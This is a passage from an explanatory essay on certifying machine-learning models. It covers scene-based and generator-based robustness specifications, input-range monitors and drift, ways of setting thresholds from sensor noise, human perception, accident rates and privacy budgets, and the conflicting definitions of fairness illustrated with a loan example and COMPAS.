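*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) argues that a model's performance requirements depend on the distribution of its inputs and outputs, so engineers need a validated operational design domain from which to sample data. The system must also keep inputs outside that domain from reaching the model. Seshia and colleagues suggest writing the distribution as a probabilistic program, which generates random scenes according to stated frequencies. An outsider could then read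 and dispute an assumption, such as that fog makes up 2% of inputs.

Averages are a poor basis for certification when rare inputs cause the worst harm. A child running into the road may be one input in a million, so a model that always missed the child would barely raise the overall failure rate. The remedy is to set a separate limit on the failure rate for each dangerous condition and use the operational profile only for the overall rate.

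### Changes to the scene instead of the pixels

An input range can also consist of changes that mean something to people, such as rotation, fog or a different viewpoint. Seshia and colleagues describe this with a semantic feature space, in which each point s lists the facts of a scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians and the shape of the road. A rendering function R turns the scene into the image that the camera would record. Their requirement is:

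for all s, s′: s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

The property requires similar scenes to produce similar outputs, even if the images differ in every pixel. For example, moving a camera slightly to the left changes nearly all the pixels but hardly changes the scene. Defining the inputs by scene also makes their range much easier to describe. A specification for rotated digits can let one angle vary between −10 and 10 degrees, whereas a pixel box lets 784 pixel values vary independently.

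Seshia and colleagues leave the meaning of "similar" open, so someone still has to decide how far an input can change before the correct answer changes too. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, and a stop sign in thick enough fog is invisible, so no classifier should have to find it.

R has an exact formula for rotation, but it is hard to obtain for fog, snow or the view around a parked lorry. In 2018, Seshia and colleagues called work on such feature spaces very preliminary. A hand-built simulator can act as R, but existing verifiers are made for neural networks and can't easily analyse a graphics program.

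### Ranges produced by a generative model

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the simulator with a second neural network that has learned from examples how images change. This generator, G, takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns a version of x with, for example, more fog. The specification is:

for all z: ‖z‖ ≤ δ ⇒ f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))) is the correct label for x

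Here μ(x) is the typical change for that image and σ(x) is its spread, and neural networks compute both. The verifier treats the generator and the classifier as a single network with input z.

Wu and colleagues tried to certify 100 correctly classified images for each type of change, with up to 20 minutes per image. These are the numbers certified for some of the changes:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
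|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, colour photographs | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Fog, colour photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Brightness, digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Rotation, digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear (slanting), digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The number of certified images falls quickly for some changes, but an uncertified image isn't necessarily misclassified, since the verifier may have run out of time.

Because δ has no physical unit, such as degrees or metres of visibility, the numbers also don't show that the classifiers tolerate blur better than rotation. The meaning of a δ of 0.2 changes with the image and the generator. A developer who wants to certify a sign detector down to 200 metres of visibility would first have to find the corresponding δ.

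Knowing the relevant change in advance does help with training. In a further test with slanted digits, Wu and colleagues could certify 87% of images at δ = 0.1 for a classifier trained on such changes, compared with 62% for one trained the ordinary way. Two other training methods gave nearly the same accuracy on generated images, 79% and 80%, so testing accuracy alone would not have shown that the verifier certified 37% of images for one and 74% for the other.

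The main objection is that the guarantee now depends on the generator. If the generator never learned to produce heavy fog, the proof doesn't cover heavy fog. In the extreme case, a generator that returned the same clear image for every z would make the specification trivially easy to meet. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the dependence and reply that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. This is a good answer for failed proofs, but a successful proof produces no counterexample, so a gap in the generator goes unnoticed.

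Wu and colleagues also cite a theorem that a generator trained well enough can very probably come close to any real change of the type it learned. But a real image may still differ slightly from every image the generator can produce, so the proof doesn't strictly include it. They add that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice and recommend checking the generated changes. This check should include real images from the conditions in question, to measure how closely the generator can reproduce them.

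Generators are still rare in the verification competition. Three of the 2026 benchmarks use them, accounting for 153 of the 3,618 instances, according to the descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reprint. One is the slanted-digit task, which *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes in nearly the same form as Wu and colleagues. In another, an aircraft taxiing controller receives generated images, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 represent all changes in the environment. An airport operator couldn't tell from these numbers whether the range includes a wet taxiway at dusk.

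The third benchmark tests a network that generates road images from inputs that include the distance to the car ahead. A second network estimates this distance from the generated image, and the verifier checks that the two distances agree. This catches a generator that draws the car at the wrong distance, unless the second network makes the same mistake, which is possible because the two networks were trained together.

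### A learned description of the input

Cheng and colleagues used a small neural network to determine which images the property should cover. The Audi network takes an image of the road and computes the next point for the car to drive to. They wanted to prove that it never directs the car far left when the road bends right. They therefore trained a classifier, which they called the input property characteriser, to recognise right bends from the values of neurons near the driving network's output rather than from the image.

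The verifier then only has to analyse the last few layers. It checks whether any combination of neuron values makes the characteriser report a right bend while the driving network steers far left. To exclude impossible combinations, Cheng and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training images, and sometimes the differences between neighbouring neurons. The images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and lanes.

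Researchers proved that a driving network doesn't steer far left on a right bend, provided its neuron values stay within the recorded limits. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead on a right bend, and suspected the network itself was at fault.

The characteriser didn't work for some conditions. When they trained it to detect traffic in the next lane, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to the driving network discarding information it doesn't need for its output, so the later neurons no longer show whether there is a car in the next lane. If the network wrongly ignores that car, this method can't be used to state the requirement that would expose the error.

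The proof also assumes that the characteriser recognises every right bend. Cheng and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee for when it doesn't. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the characteriser misses it, the claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the missed training images were safe. This can make a poor characteriser look good, much as AutoSpec's guarantee did with small boxes. For example, if 5% of images show right bends and the characteriser misses 40% of those, γ is 2% and the guarantee is 98%, even though the proof leaves out 40% of the images with right bends.

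### Detecting inputs outside the range

A certificate for a limited range is of little use if nobody notices when the system leaves that range. A monitor can check measured conditions, such as distance or rainfall, or the data that reach the model. Cheng and colleagues' monitor raises a warning when a neuron's value falls outside the limits used in the proof. Christensen and colleagues' score can also serve as a monitor. Because the score falls gradually as conditions become less familiar, a system can warn its operator before it reaches the edge of the range.

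The two approaches miss different problems. A monitor that checks rainfall and daylight won't detect a dirty lens. One that checks neuron values may detect it, but may also accept a strange image whose neuron values happen to be normal. Using both is sensible, especially since engineers can set the limits for each independently.

Monitors also interrupt operation when nothing is wrong. Christensen and colleagues' 10% limit on wrongly excluded situations would allow up to six false alarms a minute if the system checked once a second. A stricter limit would reduce false alarms but widen the range to include more conditions with little data. Christensen and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the people responsible for safety.

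### When a certificate stops applying

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in the correct answers to them. Its effect depends on what changes and on the type of evidence behind the certificate:

| What changes | Example | Effect on a proof | Effect on an estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input appear | An airline adds an airport with unusual runway markings | It still holds, but doesn't cover the new inputs | The estimate leaves out the new inputs |
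| Familiar inputs become more or less common | Fog becomes more frequent | None | The estimate may be too low or too high |
| The correct answer changes | After a recession, borrowers with the same income repay less often | It still holds, but the requirement may be out of date | The estimate is wrong |

A range monitor detects only the first of these changes reliably. More frequent fog doesn't trigger it if fog was always inside the range. The recession doesn't trigger it either, because the loan applications look the same as before. Detecting that change requires the true outcomes, which may take years to arrive for a loan.

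In *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) recount that certifiers of online services had to start rechecking them during operation in the 2010s, because a service might use different components each time it ran. For machine learning, they propose certifying the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. A developer who retrains a model on the same data could then reuse part of the evidence. But their scheme has no rule for when a change in the inputs should trigger a new check, and they list tracking a system's behaviour over time as one of the difficulties.

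Statistical tests for gradual change can show that fog has become more common, but not how much fog would push the failure rate past the certified limit. An operational profile makes it possible to calculate that amount. Suppose the camera system above is certified to have a failure probability of at most 0.5%. If the share of dusk images stays at 8% and fog replaces clear days, the system exceeds this limit once fog makes up more than about 3.3% of inputs. The operator can count foggy images without knowing whether the model got them right, and order a new certification when the share approaches 3.3%.

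This rule works only if the failure rate within each condition stays the same, so the operator also needs to label a fresh sample from time to time. The operator should use a full year of data, or the count will pass 3.3% every November.

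## How should the threshold be set?

Certifying that a camera system fails on at most 0.5% of its inputs requires somebody to choose the 0.5%. RBC Borealis gives no reason for the 0.3 in its worked example, and concedes that developers need much better ways of explaining what a threshold means to the people who rely on it. The methods for choosing one depend on what the threshold limits:

- the size of the disturbance that a model must tolerate, such as a perturbation radius
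- the probability that the model fails
- the amount that the model reveals about the people in its training data

Fairness ratios and the capability thresholds for language models are thresholds too, but people choose them by other methods.

### Measuring the sensor's noise

Engineers who want a model to tolerate sensor noise can measure the noise by photographing an unchanging scene many times in constant light and recording how much each pixel value varies. Suppose the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 on the scale of 0 to 255. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the size used in CIFAR-10, contains 3,072 values. The radius must be about 4.65 standard deviations, or 9.3/255, for 99% of noisy images to lie entirely within it. An image with three million values needs a radius of about 12/255 because it has more chances of an extreme value.

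This is close to the customary 8/255, but only because of the standard deviation I assumed. A camera whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 would need 2.3/255 for the small image. Noise tends to matter more in dim light, so the engineers should measure it in the darkest conditions the system will operate in.

The resulting specification is much stricter than the noise requires, because it also covers the most damaging pattern of shifts, which random noise almost never produces. A network can fail the specification and still almost never misread a noisy image. If noise is the only concern, a better requirement is that at most one in a million noisy copies of an image gets a different label. Engineers can test this by sampling, but they have to justify the one-in-a-million limit.

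Measured noise also says nothing about attackers, who can change an image by more than the camera does.

### The distance between classes as an upper limit

If the radius ε is too large, no classifier can satisfy the specification. For example, if a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog are less than 2ε apart, some image lies within ε of both, and the specification requires it to have both labels. Half the smallest distance between images of different classes is therefore an upper limit on ε.

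Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured this distance in four collections of images. As in most robustness specifications, the distance is the largest change in any single pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 1:

| Images | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Radius typical in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
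| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. The typical radii come from Yang and colleagues, and 0.031 is the commonly used 8/255, rounded.

They also proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to half the distance between classes. The proof uses a classifier that picks the class nearest to the image. If the classes are at least 2r apart, an image of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from the dogs. Changing the image by less than r leaves it less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the label stays the same.

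Networks trained for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lose a great deal of ordinary accuracy. This loss isn't inevitable for these images, since 8/255 is less than a third of the upper limit, although some researchers had concluded that it was. Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, which produced networks that did much better on their training images than on new ones. Four years later, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reported that researchers still struggled to train robust classifiers that generalise well. The theorem doesn't help a developer who has to ship a product this year, because the classifier in the proof needs to know every image that could belong to each class.

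The distance between classes is an upper limit on the radius, but it gives no reason to choose a radius near that limit. It also overestimates how far an image can change before its correct label changes, because the dataset is missing most of the possible images between classes, such as those halfway between a 3 and a 5.

### How a larger radius can make a model worse

People can see a different digit well before the change reaches MNIST's upper limit of 0.369. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter the correct answer. Their program takes an image of a digit and searches the training images for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations. It then changes the first image to resemble the second as closely as the radius permits.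 One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in a pixel editor.

They then showed the results to 40 people, mixed with unaltered digits. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label:

| Radius | Images changed by the program | Images changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A specification with a radius of 0.3, the usual radius for MNIST, requires the wrong answer for some images. At 0.4, it requires the wrong answer for most of the images that a person had altered by hand.

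Tramèr and colleagues tried these images on a network certified for a radius of 0.4. The certificate guaranteed that the network would keep the correct original label for at least 87% of test images under any change within that radius. On the 100 images that the program had altered, the network kept the original label 96% of the time, but it gave the label that people now gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but the network had learned to ignore changes that turn one digit into another, and ignoring them meets the certified specification.

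Training for robustness made the problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues looked at images altered within a radius of 0.3 for which people had changed their answer. An ordinary network gave the new answer for 33% of them, while a network trained to withstand changes of 0.3 gave it for none. The sample is small, but across networks trained for a range of radii, those trained for larger radii agreed with people less often. Even training for radii below 0.1 reduced agreement somewhat.

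Such images matter if the specification is about attackers, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.3 can also draw a different digit. If the specification is about sensor noise, one could fairly object that nobody meets them by accident.

Tramèr and colleagues could run the full experiment only on MNIST, the one dataset on which researchers had trained strongly robust networks. For colour photographs, they cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The upper limit for CIFAR-10, half the distance between its classes, is about 27/255, so here too a change below the limit can alter the correct answer.

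They also proved that constructing a measure of distance that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the original classification task. Such a measure would always place an image closer to others with the same correct label than to any with a different one, so anyone who had it could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example. In practice, setting the threshold requires asking people what they see in the images.

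### Using human performance as the threshold

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) derives thresholds from the answers of about 2,000 people. Its principle is that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's either. Such a change can be large, as when frost on a windscreen alters nearly every pixel but a person still easily recognises a car through it.

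They first chose the types of change from a checklist of hazards in computer vision, which lists ways in which light, air, objects and cameras can cause errors. They settled on eight, including frost, blur, low contrast and image compression. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Apply each type of change to 1,000 photographs at strengths ranging from invisible to extreme.
2. Show each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a pattern of noise that stops people from studying the afterimage, and ask whether it contained a car. Five people judged each altered photograph and five judged each original, and nobody saw two versions of the same one.
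3. Score the visual change in each altered photograph from 0 to 1. The score comes from an existing measure of how much visual information survives, and it is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image.
4. Sort the photographs by score and find the point at which people do significantly worse than on the originals.

This yields two thresholds for each type of change. Below the accuracy threshold, people are right as often as before. Below the consistency threshold, they give the same answer as before, whether or not it is right. Hu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with the small, blurry images of CIFAR-10:

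| Change | Accuracy threshold, photographs | Consistency threshold, photographs | Accuracy threshold, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not measured |
| Compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Colour changes | 0.48 | 0.48 | not measured |

People tolerate blur almost to the end of the scale but don't tolerate moderate changes in colour. A single radius for all types of change would miss this difference. The thresholds also depend on the images, as it takes much less frost to affect people when a picture is blurry. Within one collection, random subsets with 60% of the photographs gave similar thresholds, so a carmaker could measure them once for its own camera and roads and reuse them. The measurement takes little time, since 5,000 glances of a fifth of a second add up to 1,000 seconds of viewing for each type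 of change.

To meet the accuracy requirement, a model must do at least as well on images altered by less than the threshold as on the originals. Hu and colleagues tested 13 well-known image classifiers against their requirements, and none passed at the 95% confidence level. One classifier that ranked first of seven on a standard benchmark of compressed images ranked fifth when the test covered the whole range of compression that people tolerate.

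None of the classifiers passed, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. One of them, ResNet50, correctly classified 99.53% of clean photographs and 99.08% of noisy ones. To pass at 95% confidence, a classifier's measured loss in accuracy on noisy photographs had to be below zero by 1.645 times the statistical uncertainty, which was 0.61 percentage points for ResNet50. ResNet50 therefore had to score about one percentage point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones, but its accuracy on clean ones was already within half a point of 100%. A larger test would reduce the uncertainty. A developer could also permit a small loss, such as half a point, but would need to justify that figure.

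Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard for a model to match, but it could also be too easy. Their participants saw each image for a fifth of a second, which makes for a fair comparison with a machine, but a driver can watch a shape in the fog for several seconds. The requirement also concerns average accuracy, so a model could meet it while failing on one kind of car in frost. Human performance works best as a threshold when a machine takes over a task that people do by eye. If the machine has an infrared camera, it should probably detect pedestrians whom no driver could see.

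Even so, this is the most convincing of the methods described here for choosing a disturbance size. It avoids the error that Tramèr and colleagues found, because people decide when the correct answer has changed. Anyone who doubts a threshold can also repeat the experiment.

### Working back from an accident rate

A tolerable probability of failure can come from a tolerable rate of accidents. Let A be the number of accidents per hour that people are prepared to accept, n the number of decisions the model makes per hour, and c the share of wrong decisions that cause an accident. The model's probability of error per decision, p, must then satisfy

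p ≤ A / (n × c)

Suppose A is one accident per million hours. The model analyses ten images per second, which makes 36,000 decisions per hour, and one wrong decision in 1,000 causes an accident. The limit is

p ≤ 0.000001 / (36,000 × 0.001) = 1 / 36,000,000

or about 2.8 errors in 100 million decisions.

Testing can show that a model meets this limit, but it takes a lot of tests. If the true error probability were exactly p, the chance of seeing no error in N independent tests would be (1 − p)ᴺ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, which gives

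N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p ≈ 108 million

All 108 million tests must succeed. If one fails, the required number rises to about 171 million.

At ten images per second, a car collects 108 million images in 3,000 hours. Demonstrating the accident rate directly would take three million hours without an accident, a thousand times as long. The entire reduction comes from assuming that only one error in 1,000 causes an accident. If the true share is one in 100, the test results will look the same, but the car will have ten times as many accidents as planned.

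### What breaks the calculation

The most serious problem is that errors come in clusters, since a network may miss the same pedestrian in image after image. As a result, 3,000 hours of driving contain far fewer than 108 million independent tests. If the scene changes enough to count as a new test once a minute, 108 million tests take about 205 years of non-stop driving, or 75 days for a fleet of 1,000 cars. Clustering also means that c isn't a fixed number. At ten images per second, one missed image is usually harmless, while 30 in a row may be fatal. Counting encounters instead of images makes more sense, with an error defined as missing a pedestrian for so long that the car can't brake in time.

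Other assumptions can fail too:

- The model is rarely the only thing that can cause an accident. If brakes, steering and other road users account for 90% of the tolerable accidents, the model's share is 10%. Its limit falls to 2.8 errors per billion decisions, and the number of tests rises to about 1.08 billion.
- The mix of conditions in the tests has to match the system's operational profile.
- Somebody has to know the right answer for each test. If the people who label the images make one mistake in 1,000, a perfect model will appear to fail 108,000 times, and someone will have to check every case.
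- The result applies to one version of the model. After retraining, the count starts again, unless the developer can show that the old tests still apply.

Engineers often reduce the burden by adding a second, independent detector, such as a radar. If an accident requires both to fail at once, each can be allowed to fail with probability √p, or about one in 6,000. Showing this takes only about 18,000 tests for each detector. But if just 1% of one detector's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as heavy snow, both will fail together about 1.7 times in a million, which is 60 times the limit. Relying on this smaller number of tests therefore requires evidence that the detectors fail for different reasons, which testing each one separately doesn't provide.

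The calculation is still worth doing despite these problems. It shows which numbers matter most and, often early on, that testing alone can't support a claim. A developer who learns that running 108 million labelled tests is infeasible can lower the speed, add a detector or have a person check the output, each of which changes a term in the formula.

### Who decides what is tolerable

The accident rate at the start of the calculation is a judgement about how much harm people should accept. Safety regulators mostly use two principles to set it.

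British law requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. As a rough guide, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. For risks between these limits, the comparison of cost and harm determines which measures are required.

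Suppose someone spends 300 hours a year in the car from the example, and one accident in ten kills the occupant. The risk of death is then 3 in 100,000 per year, which lies between the limits. Across the 10,000 cars sold, the manufacturer should expect three deaths in ten years. A second camera would halve that number. If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £3 million. At £200 per car the cameras cost £2 million, so the manufacturer has to fit them. At £1,000 per car they cost £10 million, more than three times the benefit, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate. The principle therefore produces a threshold only after someone has established the price of the camera and put a monetary value on preventing a death. The threshold also becomes stricter as cameras get cheaper.

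Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling reject this kind of reasoning in their 2004 book *Priceless*, arguing that putting a price on lives hides moral choices behind technical ones. Its defenders reply that every safety budget implies a price on lives, and that it is better to state that price.

The other principle is that a new system must be no worse than the one it replaces. French railways have long used a version of it. It avoids putting a monetary value on lives and starts from existing accident records, but the two systems must be compared under the same conditions. If human drivers have one accident per million hours overall and one per five million on clear motorways, an automated system that drives only on clear motorways and matches the overall rate has five times the accident rate of the people it replaces. The comparison also depends on whether the human average includes drunk drivers.

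People dispute this principle from both sides. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that introducing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than people would save more lives in the long run than waiting until they are nearly perfect. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a better average isn't enough, because a car could reduce deaths overall and still kill more pedestrians, which few people would accept. I find Koopman's objection persuasive. The remedy, as with rare but dangerous conditions, is to set a separate rate for each group at risk. But each extra rate needs its own evidence, which takes as many tests for a small group as for everyone.

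### How much a model may reveal about a person

A trained model can reveal whether someone's record was in its training data, and sometimes the record itself. Differential privacy is a property that limits this. Its threshold is also called ε but is unrelated to the perturbation radius. A larger privacy ε is a weaker requirement, whereas a larger radius is a stricter one.

Let M be a training procedure that adds random noise, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S any set of models that the training might produce. The requirement is:

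for all D, D′ and S: Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Whatever model comes out, it must have been nearly as likely without that person's data. This limits how much an observer can learn from it. If the observer is trying to decide between D and D′, the odds after seeing the model are at most e^ε times the odds before:

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
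|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, an observer who thought your record was as likely as not to be in the data can become at most 73% sure that it is. With ε = 8, even an observer who started with strong doubts can become almost certain. These are worst cases, and a real observer may learn much less. But a promise of differential privacy that doesn't state ε guarantees almost nothing.

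Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, give the extreme example of a program that publishes one targeted person's record 99% of the time if that person is in the database, and a random value otherwise. If records can have a million different values, the person's presence makes the program about a million times as likely to publish that record. This still meets the definition of differential privacy with ε = 14, which allows a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. At the time, researchers were testing algorithms with values of ε from 0.01 to 7, often without explaining their choice.

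### Choosing ε from the harm it permits

Hsu and colleagues propose to calculate ε from money. Each person faces some expected cost E from a study even without taking part, because the harm might happen anyway. Taking part raises this expected cost by at most

(e^ε − 1) × E

The organiser must pay each participant this amount, and the total must fit the budget. The results must also be accurate enough, which requires either more participants or a larger ε. A study is feasible if some combination of ε and number of participants meets both conditions.

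Hsu and colleagues first consider a study with a budget of $30,000 that estimates what share of people have some characteristic, to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With an ε of 0.0083 and about 20,000 participants, the study is feasible as long as E is below about $182. Smokers fear that their insurer will find out that they smoke and charge them $1,274 more. Hsu and colleagues put the chance of that at 20% even without the study, so E is about $255, which is too high for any value of ε to make the study feasible. For people who fear that someone will publish their film ratings, a loss of $2,500 with a chance of 1 in 10,000 gives an E of only 25 cents.

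A study that answers 10,000 questions about the same people needs a larger ε. For the film ratings and a budget of $2 million, Hsu and colleagues arrive at ε = 2.3, with 870,000 participants paid about $2.20 each. For anonymous users of a social network, where E is $1, Hsu and colleagues give ε = 1.5, with 1.3 million participants paid $3.50 each. This second result can't be right, since the payments total about $4.5 million and the budget is $2 million. By their own formulas, the budget requires an ε below about 0.18 and more than ten million participants. The error doesn't invalidate the method, and readers can find it only because the method ties ε to a sum of money.

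People whose data end up in a machine learning model seldom get an offer of payment. Hsu and colleagues cover a similar case, in which a university already holds its students' records. They replace the budget with a cap H on the expected harm to each student, which gives

ε ≤ ln(1 + H / E)

Suppose publication of a student's grades would cost the student $12,500 in lost pay and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening anyway. The expected cost E is then $12.50, and a $10 cap on the increase in that cost gives an ε of at most 0.59. E is the weak point, because it is a guess about rare events and puts a price on harms such as the exposure of a dissident. Even so, people can debate a 1 in 1,000 chance more easily than an ε of 0.59.

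*Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy* (2023) derives ε from the disclosure risk that the data holder will accept. *Differential Privacy* (2015), which is not the paper by Hsu and colleagues, derives it from the accuracy that the analyst wants. Suppose an analyst needs a count to be within 10 of the true number 95% of the time. With Laplace noise, the usual kind, ε must be at least ln(20) / 10, or about 0.3. If the count must be within 1, ε must be at least about 3. This method shows how much privacy must be given up for a given accuracy, but it sets the level of privacy by what the analyst wants, without considering the wishes of the people in the data. According to *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020), Abowd and Schmutte consider both sides by treating the choice as a problem for a social planner, who weighs the public's interest in accurate statistics against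 its interest in privacy.

### The values that organisations use

In its draft guidance on differential privacy, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) described an ε of at most 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong privacy in most cases. It said that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, but that values near the top of this range don't always give meaningful privacy. It also said that how to set ε remains an open question. NIST published the final version in March 2025 as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

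The US Census Bureau's experience shows how an organisation can end up with a high ε. According to *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (2022), the Bureau chose ε in an early project from graphs that plotted privacy loss against accuracy, and the value was far higher than the inventors of differential privacy had envisioned. The graphs made the loss of accuracy easy to see, in counts that officials use every day, but they showed privacy loss only as ε, with no comparable measure of harm to a person. For the population data used to redraw voting districts after the 2020 census, the Bureau set a total ε of 19.61.

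Two organisations with the same ε may also promise different levels of privacy, because ε applies to a unit, which may be everything a person contributed or only a single record. If someone has written 50 messages and the unit is one message, an ε of 1 means that person's total ε can be as high as 50. ε also adds up when the same data is reused. Ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of up to 1, so a developer who trains a new model on the same records every month has to divide the total among the models.

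For values of ε above 1, where the guarantee is weak, a developer can measure how much a model leaks in practice. One way is to train models with and without certain records and have an attacker guess which models were trained on them. If the attacker is right 52% of the time, it falls far short of the worst case that ε = 8 allows. This doesn't prove that the model leaks little, because a better attacker may succeed more often, but it gives the people in the data a figure they can understand.

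### Tying the number to a consequence

A disturbance size, a failure probability or a privacy ε can be defended if somebody can state and check what would happen if the number were different. Doubling the error limit from 2.8 to 5.6 in 100 million doubles the accidents that the model is allowed to cause. Doubling ε from 1 to 2 means that an observer who starts at even odds on whether a person's data was used can become up to 88% sure, rather than 73%. If a camera's noise stays below 9.3/255, doubling the radius from that level adds no protection against the noise and may teach the model to ignore changes that matter. But if a developer uses 8/255 only because others do, nobody can say what a driver would gain or lose at 16/255.

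## How should one choose between properties that conflict?

Two properties conflict when no model can meet both, or when improving a model on one makes it worse on the other. For example, training a network to be robust over too large a perturbation radius teaches it to ignore changes that matter. The principles in documents that guide language models can also contradict each other. Fairness is the clearest case, because researchers have proved that several common definitions of it conflict and under what conditions.

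### One loan model and three definitions

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups. In Group A, 50% of applicants would repay a loan, and in Group B 20% would. In both groups, the bank's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not. These are the results for 100 applicants from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
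| Approved, and would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, but would not repay | 10 | 16 |
| Approved in total | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The model has equal error rates, since a reliable borrower has the same chance of a loan in either group. But it fails predictive parity, which requires approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay. It also fails demographic parity, because it approves 50% of Group A and 32% of Group B, a ratio of 0.64.

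The bank could try to repair either failure by using a different cut-off for Group B. With plausible figures for a model of this quality, the results would be:

| Aim | Group B repayers approved | Group B non-repayers approved | Ratio of approval rates | Approved Group B applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 80% | 20% | 0.64 | 50% |
| Predictive parity | 40% | 2.5% | 0.20 | 80% |
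| Demographic parity | 90% | 40% | 1.00 | 36% |

If the bank satisfies predictive parity, it denies loans to half of the Group B applicants who would repay them. If it satisfies demographic parity instead, it lends to nearly all of those applicants, but also to twice as many people who will default, which can hurt the borrowers as well as the bank.

### What the theorems prove

A better model would reduce these costs, but it would almost never remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an equation that links the quantities. In terms of the loan example, let p be the share of a group that would repay, v the share of approved applicants who repay, t the share of repayers whom the model approves, and f the share of non-repayers whom it approves. Then:

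f = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × t

For Group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for Group B 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. If v and t are the same in both groups but p differs, f has to differ too, unless nobody who gets a loan defaults, in which case f is zero in both groups. To reach 80% for both v and t in Group B, the model would have to approve only 5% of non-repayers there, compared with 20% in Group A.

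Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who receive a score of 70%, 70% repay.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would not repay have the same average score in both groups.

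A model can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group would repay. This applies to any method of scoring, including a loan officer's judgment. Allowing small violations helps little, because a model that nearly meets all three conditions must predict almost perfectly or score groups with almost equal base rates.

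The theorems explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that a high-risk label implied the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims were correct, but the tool could not have both predictive parity and equal error rates because the groups reoffended at different rates. In the data on 6,150 defendants that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

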